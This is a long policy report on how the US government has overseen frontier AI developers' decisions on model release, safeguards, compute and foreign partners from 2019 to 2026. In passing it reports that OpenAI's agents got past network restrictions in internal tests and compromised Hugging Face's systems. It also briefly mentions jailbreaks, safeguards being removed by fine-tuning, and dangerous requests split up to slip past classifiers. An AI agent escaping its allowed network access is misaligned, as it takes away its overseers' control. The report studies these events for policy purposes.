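# The government's role in AI developers' decisions on release, safeguards, computing power and foreign partners

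## Which company decisions affect national security, and what accountability would require

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train them. These frontier developers also decide when a model goes on sale, how well it resists misuse, who gets the computing power to run it, and which foreign governments and firms may have it. For years the United States government mostly asked for promises about such decisions, but in 2026 it began to restrict releases.

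Earlier strategic technologies, such as the atomic bomb and the early internet, came out of government programmes, but modern AI grew up in private firms. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts the American share of the world's compute (the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models) at 74.4 percent. Almost 94 percent of that share is privately owned. Training one leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries. At that price, a university cannot build its own copy of a model to check the developer's claims.

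### How a model reaches its users

Training produces weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so it matters a great deal who has the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model posts its weights for anyone to download. Researchers can then study the model's internals, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to an outside firm, but nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded. The model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks, are also easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper against restricting such models, accepts a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes. It objects that the same attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which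 OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers retrain. It did, but OpenAI can close its retraining service, while the developer of an open-weight model can't stop people from retraining copies they have downloaded.

A public service such as ChatGPT keeps the weights on the developer's machines. Because users send their prompts over the internet, the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten safeguards or switch the model off. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that users may have to expose their prompts to the provider, and that cost or eligibility rules shut some of them out. Withdrawing the model also doesn't take back what users have already obtained from it, such as working attack code.

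Limited release uses the same technical arrangement, but only chosen organisations get accounts. The developer can revoke those accounts, provided it knows who is logging in. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Within weeks, unauthorised users had reportedly found a way in, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

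Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model it has not released, for instance to write its own code. Stopping this is simple in principle, because the developer controls every copy, but it is hard for outsiders to detect. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. An unreleased model can also affect systems outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers over many steps) got past network restrictions during internal training and tests between May and July 2026, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

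### Four decisions and where they lead

The decision to release is the easiest to follow through to a security consequence. Take a model that is good at finding flaws in software. If its developer opens it to everyone, attackers and defenders can start on the same day, but their jobs differ. An attacker needs one usable flaw. The maker of the software has to find that flaw, write a patch and get customers to install it. Security engineers use the term zero-day for a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Even after somebody detects such an attack, the flaw stays open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to research cited by Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

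A developer can give defenders a head start instead. Commey sets out what the head start has to achieve: defenders must have their protection running before attackers get a comparable model by some other route, and before the public release. Suppose, as Commey does, that both waits are random, with a constant rate per year at which each one ends. Call the defenders' rate μ, the attackers' rate λ, and the length of the head start τ years. The chance that the defenders get there in time is then

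μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so attackers take an average of about 1.05 years to find another route to the capability. If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4), a three-month head start works about 57 percent of the time and a six-month one about 74 percent. No head start works more than 81 percent of the time, because attackers sometimes find another route first. These percentages depend on the assumed rates. Under this model, holding back may not always be the safe choice. If well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, a restriction creates a period when those attackers have the capability and the defenders don't. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since a public release also equips casual attackers who would otherwise have had nothing.

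Mosk compared large American firms that received Mythos early with Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed in their own products, and the share of those flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 1.4 percent. Anthropic picked the firms, so this was not a randomized trial, and the records do not show whether customers installed the patches. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the fear that disclosing more flaws simply helps attackers.

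Developers also make a less visible choice about how strict their safeguards should be. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, add safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests and answers) and monitor accounts. A strict classifier blocks legitimate requests from chemists and security engineers, who may switch to a competitor. A lax one might catch a plain request for a nerve agent but miss the same request when a user splits it into a dozen ordinary-looking questions about synthesis. The developer may never learn that the user has obtained a procedure that no textbook sets out in one place.

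Scale AI, which builds and sells tests for AI systems, worked with the US government's testing centre to try about 30 frontier models on 600 chemistry questions of this ambiguous kind. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, and Scale's researchers found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. The models got only about half the answers right, and the best about 67 percent, so an answer was often no help. Scale may also benefit commercially from findings that show a need for testing. But the result fits wider concerns about misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing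 biological weapons. The developers themselves decided how to respond to those test results.

Safeguards can also fail after release. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so for a whole class of harmful tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* summarises Anthropic's account, according to which a possible jailbreak led to the government's June 2026 order against the company's Fable 5 model.

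Compute is scarce, so a developer has to divide it among training the next model, serving paying customers, and work that mainly benefits others. If large customers get priority, a small firm that writes scheduling software for rural hospitals may have to wait to scan its code for vulnerabilities. A criminal group using a stolen account or a comparable foreign model could scan the software first and disable the hospitals' systems. This could happen because someone at the developer approved a capacity plan, without making any decision about hospitals. Open weights solve only part of this problem, because a defender who can download a very large model still needs the machines to run it.

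Anthropic offered early access to Mythos and up to $100 million in usage credits, which mostly benefited big firms. But Mosk found that firms without access then got more attention from independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, though these researchers had weaker tools. The researchers moved away from code that the favoured firms were now searching with Mythos. Those who had worked only on the favoured firms' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

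Selling access to a company abroad can give a rival a model's capabilities without anyone stealing the weights. The company can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, and the original developer cannot switch it off. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes Anthropic's repeated warnings that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy models this way.

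Denying foreigners access to AI models also has drawbacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, argues that the abilities that make a government want to restrict a model, such as finding software flaws without human help, are the ones that friendly countries' defenders need. Companies already decide for themselves which foreigners to exclude. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on users in China and other unsupported regions to any company with majority owners there, wherever it operates. Mosk likens the effect to that of an export control, except that a private firm wrote the rule.

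### Why a company might choose differently from the public

Economists would call this problem an externality, because part of the harm falls on people who have no say in the decision. Commey writes a company's payoff as π − χJ, where π is its profit from a given form of release, J is the expected harm, and χ is the share of that harm the company itself bears. In a hypothetical case where a release would earn $200 million and cause $1 billion of expected harm, a company that bears a tenth of the harm would still have a payoff of $100 million. Profit also leaves out much of the benefit to users, so a company may instead be too cautious and hold back a model that would have done defenders more good than harm.

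Several things keep χ small. Bengio and colleagues observe that harm from AI is often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and legal responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms that build products on the model, and the users. Competition adds pressure for speed, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the leaders' claim that none of them can slow down alone, since each company controls only its own speed. The claim is also convenient for the leaders, because it explains why a company continues at a pace it considers unsafe.

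Developers and government each know things the other does not, and Egan and colleagues call the result "a public problem in private hands". A developer knows its training data, the problems that came up during development and the results of its internal tests, and it chooses which of these to publish. Government holds classified knowledge of what hostile states and terrorist groups are trying to do, and of which details about a pathogen or a warhead matter. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, because it could not judge nuclear risks from its own knowledge.

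The companies can fairly reply that they employ most of the people who understand these systems and that they see abuse first, in their own logs. Even *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), a paper about the limits of developers' authority, expects them to remain indispensable for evaluating capabilities, detecting abuse and reporting incidents. They also have a reason to be careful, because a developer whose model helped to cause a disaster would face lawsuits, the loss of its customers and perhaps the end of public tolerance for the industry. Egan and colleagues note that American approvals of new nuclear reactors stopped for more than 30 years after the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents, even though Three Mile Island killed nobody.

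Companies also have the advantage of speed. Models improve from month to month, while a major law takes years. Anthropic was able to restrict Mythos on its own authority before any American regulator had a rule to apply. Opponents of regulation add that clumsy rules drive the work elsewhere. Egan and colleagues cite Europe as a warning, since its organisations contributed just under a fifth of notable models in 2021 but 5.2 percent in 2024. The EU's AI Act only became law in 2024, so it can explain little of that fall, and Egan and colleagues acknowledge that regulation is not the only cause.

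The reply shows that developers should do much of the testing and be able to act quickly, but it gives much weaker support for letting them make the final decision. Concern for its reputation restrains a company when it expects to be blamed, and it may never be blamed for harm that is hard to trace. The Mythos decision seems to have turned out well, but no American regulator could have stopped Anthropic from launching the model broadly and rapidly or posting its weights. Just Security asks what would happen if the next developer with such a model chose to do either.

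### Three questions to ask of any decision

An accountability gap exists where a decision has public consequences and no outside body can see it, contest it or hold anyone answerable for it. Three questions show whether there is one:

1. Who outside the company knew?
2. Who could object to the decision or stop it?
3. Who answered for it afterwards?

These questions are adapted from a set that Rosenbacke and colleagues put to AI laboratories, and their paper helps in judging the answers. Information has to arrive while it can still change a decision. A safety document published on launch day tells the public about a choice already made. An evaluator who can only inspect and warn cannot stop a release. On the third question, the paper distinguishes answerability from accountability. A company is answerable if it explains itself after an incident, but it is accountable only if the explanation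 can lead to a consequence, such as a correction, compensation or a penalty. The paper also calls for a named person behind each decision, a date, a figure that outsiders can check, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested.

How much each question matters depends on the form of release. Nobody can undo the release of open weights, so an objection matters only if it comes beforehand. Stopping a public service can still help, even if it happens late. For internal deployment, the first question matters far more than the others, because outsiders cannot object to a model they don't know exists. The answers can also differ. State laws in California and New York require frontier developers to disclose information about their models' capabilities but, as Just Security points out, give regulators no power to halt a deployment.

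### The same questions for government

Officials who overrule a company make a decision with public consequences too. Five American bodies do most of this work:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models; it was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.
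- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's electronic-intelligence agency, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning that their hacking ability passes a classified threshold.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director is the White House's cyber policy office, whose head the NSA director consults on those designations.
- The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the export-control bureau, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the June 2026 order to Anthropic.
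- The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control bureau, decides which technology needs a licence to go abroad, and can impose that requirement on a single company by confidential letter.

The lines between the government bodies involved are not firm. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its test results. When a testing body stops publishing, someone outside the company still knows about a model's dangers, but the public cannot tell what the government learned or whether it acted.

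The June order shows how these questions apply to an official decision. Commerce told Anthropic in a confidential letter that foreign nationals could not use two of its models without a licence, and the letter became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, therefore had no formal chance to object. Kessler answered questions in public, but only partly. He said the technical assessment was done elsewhere in Commerce, and he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained about the models beforehand.

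The NSA's designations rest on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and companies gain no right they could enforce in court. Developers can decline to hand over a model for review, but they cannot refuse the designation or see or contest the test behind it, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense (2026).

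A published hacking test could show adversaries what the NSA looks for. Developers could also train their models to do well on it, which is why Scale kept its chemistry questions private. These risks justify keeping the questions secret, but they don't obviously justify hiding who decides, on what grounds, and how a company can ask for a decision to be reconsidered. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts publishing the criteria and the process first among the measures it recommends to governments that restrict frontier models.

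## 2019 to early 2026: companies decide, and government asks, then steps back

### GPT-2: one company judges the danger and the timing

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a news story or piece of fiction for several paragraphs. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects, but on others it wandered off topic or described impossible events such as fires burning under water.

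OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the model to write fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, or to impersonate others online. It therefore published only a much smaller version and kept back the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. In May it released a second version, with 345 million parameters, and shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security. It released the full model in November. The paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls this a staged release, in which the developer uses the time between stages to study harms and watch for abuse.

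OpenAI said it based the May decision on how easily each model size produced coherent text, how much human help that took, how soon others would build something similar, what misuse had already appeared, and how much demand there was for good uses. It thought the 345-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and believed that many others could already train a model as capable as the 345-million version. These were all OpenAI's own estimates. In February it had admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

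*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post written the next day to argue for release, pointed to that admission. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* took OpenAI's side, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Outsiders could debate this because OpenAI had announced the model before releasing it, which is more notice than the public usually gets. But no official had the job of checking OpenAI's estimates, and no law would have applied if the company had posted the full weights on the first day.

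OpenAI suggested that governments start measuring what AI systems could do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors, instead of the developer, choose who gets early access to a model. It argued that when the company chooses, outside testers may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. Developers kept choosing their own early users, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026.

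Staged release also works only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and the company lost control of the timetable.

For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the weights on its own machines and sold access to the model, as most frontier developers now do. Three people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

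### 2023: the White House asks for promises

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months the White House was calling in the heads of AI companies. On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the official fact sheet in a database of AI policy documents, lists them. The companies promised to:

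1. test their systems before release, partly through independent experts;
2. share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers;
3. protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
5. help users to recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks;
6. report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
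7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The administration presented the promises as temporary. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

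In the first promise, the companies agreed to test their models before release. They did not say what result would make them hold a model back, and the White House did not ask to see the results first. No one set a penalty for breaking a promise or a procedure for checking whether a company had kept it.

The promises also covered a limited set of models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Products already on sale were therefore excluded. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. That brought in companies behind the frontier, but it also let a company release a model slightly weaker than its best without the promises applying.

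No federal regulation has yet replaced these commitments, though state laws and the EU's AI Act now require some of the same disclosures.

### Executive Order 14110: reports on the largest training runs

The administration's next step was compulsory. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone to make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), a model counted even if its safeguards kept users away from the dangerous abilities. The companies had to report:

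- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated intruders;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the part of an attacker, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued its own red-teaming guidance, the third item included any tests the company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself.

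A model was reportable if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, though Commerce could refine this definition later. Ten thousand Nvidia A100s, a common AI chip of the period, would need about a year to do 10²⁶ calculations, running at their full speed of 312 trillion a second each. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report its location and total capacity. Such a cluster could in theory do 10²⁶ calculations in less than twelve days.

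*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives reasons for basing thresholds on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, even when the worry is about weapons. A company can estimate this figure before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The figure is easy to calculate, and the cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without learning how the model works. Compute also roughly tracks ability, because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

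Heim and Koessler also describe the measure's weaknesses. Some very large models may be harmless, and some small ones dangerous. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total. A model could therefore stay below the threshold but perform like one above it. Heim and Koessler conclude that officials should use compute to choose which models to examine, and tests of those models to decide what the company must do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise finds that lawmakers use the measure mainly because it identifies models of concern in advance, though imperfectly.

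The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey on January 26, 2024. Its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that, by the order's first anniversary, companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The department had also proposed, in the Federal Register (2024), that companies notify the Bureau of Industry and Security each quarter of any large training run planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use".

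Under that timetable, the bureau would probably have known about a large training run before it began, but it might not have seen the safety results before the model was released. A company that answered the April questions, finished its tests in late May and released the model in June would not have had to send the new results until the July round. The reports would also have been confidential.

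The order's reporting section did not let Commerce approve, delay or forbid a release, even if a company reported promptly. If a company had reported that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the department would have had to find another law to use or persuade the company to wait. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* noted that when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey, she did not say what the government might do with the information.

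The legal basis helps explain this. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute for ensuring that American industry can supply the country's defence. It lets the president demand information from companies to study what industry can provide. The bureau therefore justified the reports as a way to learn whether defence manufacturers could get AI models, whether those models were reliable and secure enough for them, and what enemies might do with similar ones.

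Critics thought even this stretched the statute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Raimondo at a hearing in June 2024 that the Act was for securing supplies in wartime. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) complains that she cited other uses of the Act, such as for semiconductors, and did not defend this one. The foundation campaigns against regulation and chose an extract that suited its position. The bureau had an answer, since the Act expressly allows studies of the industrial base. But a power to collect information under a defence-supply law is a weak legal basis for deciding which products may go on sale, and the order did not try to use it for that.

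### 2024: the companies' own red lines, and early access for testers

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced safety commitments from 16 companies. The group was much more international than the one at the White House, and included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

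Under these commitments, each company would decide at what point a severe risk became intolerable, check how close its models were to that point, and explain what it would do on reaching it. "In the extreme", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below its threshold. Each company would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

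The promise is stronger than anything in the White House list, but the company controls every part of it. It chooses the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate". It also runs or commissions the tests, judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and may revise its approach later if it publishes the reasons. A developer that wanted to release a model could sincerely conclude that the remaining risk was just below its own threshold. The company may withhold details from the public if they would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, though it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

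At the first summit in this series, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given UK AISI that access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

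The United States made its own testing more formal that summer. It had created the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, after Biden's order. On August 29, 2024, the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, called the agreements the first of their kind in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By the end of October, the institute had completed its first test of a model before release.

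Under the executive order, officials read what a company wrote about its own tests. The agreements let government scientists try a model themselves while the company could still change it, which they had not been able to do before. However, companies still decided whether to give access. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding, and their announcement does not mention any right to delay a launch. An institute that criticized one model too strongly might have worried about losing access to the next, a problem the 2021 proposal for a release board was meant to solve.

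CAISI reached further testing agreements with developers in 2026.

### 2025: the administration revokes the order

President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. This ended the instruction to collect reports on large training runs, the only part of the arrangement that was mandatory for companies. The voluntary commitments remained in place because companies had made them without a president's order. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained.

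A new order three days later made it federal policy to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Vice President J.D. Vance argued for this approach at the Paris summit in February, telling other governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would protect the public or only the company.

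In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety". Lutnick said that national security had too often served as a cover for regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. The renamed centre kept the job of testing models under voluntary agreements, with a narrower focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign rivals' models. It also became the industry's main government contact.

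The administration then turned to state AI laws. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, traces federal policy from the January 2025 order to a December 2025 order that sought to counter those laws, and then to a March 2026 framework in which the administration asked Congress for a single federal approach. Following many different state rules is a real burden for companies, and Congress is the obvious body to remove it. The problem is that the administration was trying to hold back the states' rules before Congress had agreed on any of its own.

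The light-touch argument is also stronger against some rules than others. It is a good argument against a licensing system, in which a company would need official permission for every new model and a large legal department to get it, but Executive Order 14110 did not create one. The Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated that its quarterly reports would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, about the working time of two or three people. Every company affected was large and rich, and smaller competitors would have had nothing to file.

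A stronger objection was that the order might not have stayed so small. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more companies can train models above a fixed threshold, including some with much less money. Heim and Koessler accept that the threshold might then have to move up. It might also have to move down, because efficient training makes smaller models more capable. Commerce had the authority to adjust it in either direction, but the administration chose to end the reporting altogether.

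About 16 months after that decision, Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, gave the federal government a role again before models are released. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. The new order selects models by their hacking ability instead of the compute used to train them.

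### Did the companies keep their promises?

Between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, federal policy on frontier models relied heavily on what companies had volunteered to do. The fullest evidence of how this worked comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments.

The researchers broke the eight commitments down into 30 indicators, each in the exact words of the original text. One, for example, is whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They then searched the companies' published documents up to December 31, 2024, and gave one point for each indicator where they found enough evidence and none otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording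 in the commitments, which makes it hard to say what a company must do to count as "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, missing five indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7. So the companies whose models raise the most serious security questions did better than the rest.

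The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, having published nothing to show that they were meeting this promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three indicators. Some of the zeros are less alarming because several signatories mostly don't develop their own models and have few weights to guard.

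Scores were even lower on the single indicator for sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, through their testing agreements of August 2024. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every type of risk in the commitments. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Every company reported its models' capabilities, and Wang and colleagues observe that doing so is also good marketing.

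These scores measure what companies published, which is not the same as what they did. Companies promised public disclosure only in the sixth commitment. A company might protect its weights very well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description would help a thief. By October 2024 companies had also been sending Commerce confidential reports under the Defense Production Act. A study of public documents could not count these, so the figure for sharing with government is probably too low. But the reports were compulsory, so they would be poor evidence that companies had kept a promise.

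The method can also overstate what companies have done. The researchers gave a point when they found a satisfactory document, without checking whether the company did what it described. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The average score for labelling AI content was 92.2 percent, but half the companies made no images or audio and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9 percent. Such a study also can't show how much the companies would have done anyway. To address this, Wang and colleagues propose that signatories report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done because of it.

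An earlier check reached a similar result. On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information, reporting to the public and letting outsiders report flaws. Although the two checks used methods with different weaknesses, both suggest that the companies did more of the work they could do privately than of the work that would let other people check on them.

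In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a broader scorecard of seven developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and no company did better than a D on planning for the control of very advanced systems. The reviewers judged what companies ought to do, so the grades reflect the reviewers' standards more than whether companies had kept particular promises.

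A developer can release a model before publishing the safety information it promised. In March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most intelligent model, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published one about three weeks after the launch. Members of the public were using the model during those weeks, so the label "experimental" did little to limit the risk, and outsiders could not check the safety tests while people were deciding whether to rely on the model.

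In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed at software developers, without its own safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". The text of OpenAI's White House commitments gave this some support, since they covered only models more powerful overall than the best that existed, and OpenAI already had stronger ones. But GPT-4.1 was better at writing software than some models OpenAI had published safety reports on, and the commitments named nobody outside the company who could decide whether it was covered.

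## 2024 to 2026: data centres, chips and business partners abroad

Under the voluntary promises, developers could release a model whenever they liked. They had less freedom over where to run it, because exporting the most advanced AI chips to many countries requires a US licence. Between 2024 and 2026, American companies agreed to build some of the world's largest data centres in the Gulf, and the licence requirement was the US government's strongest means of controlling those plans.

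### Why it matters where the chips are

A data centre needs a copy of a model's weights to run it. Microsoft uses its chips in the United Arab Emirates to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the weights of those models are presumably stored in the country. Encryption and guards make theft harder, but a technician in the building, or a local intelligence service that recruits one, has opportunities that a remote hacker does not.

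A buyer in a friendly country can also resell chips to someone who could not have bought them directly, which export officials call diversion. Even when chips stay in the country where they were sold, a Chinese company can use them by buying them through a subsidiary there or by renting time on someone else's chips over the internet.

The host government controls the land, the permits and usually the electricity, so it could put pressure on a foreign operator without interfering with the chips themselves. The host government's enemies can also threaten a data centre. In March 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

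Egan and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is American. This gives the US government more authority over AI compute than any other government has. Building data centres abroad weakens that authority, especially if a foreign company owns the machines. An American court can order Microsoft to switch off its machines in Abu Dhabi, though American police cannot enter the building. If an Emirati company owns the machines, the US government has to rely on its export rules, which still apply to the chips after delivery, and on threatening to withhold the next shipment.

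### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. It used to have extensive links with Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the genetics firm BGI. In November 2023 The New York Times reported on G42's ties to China, including its links with Huawei, a telecoms manufacturer under US sanctions. Weeks later G42 said it was dropping its Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained that "we cannot work with both sides" (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*).

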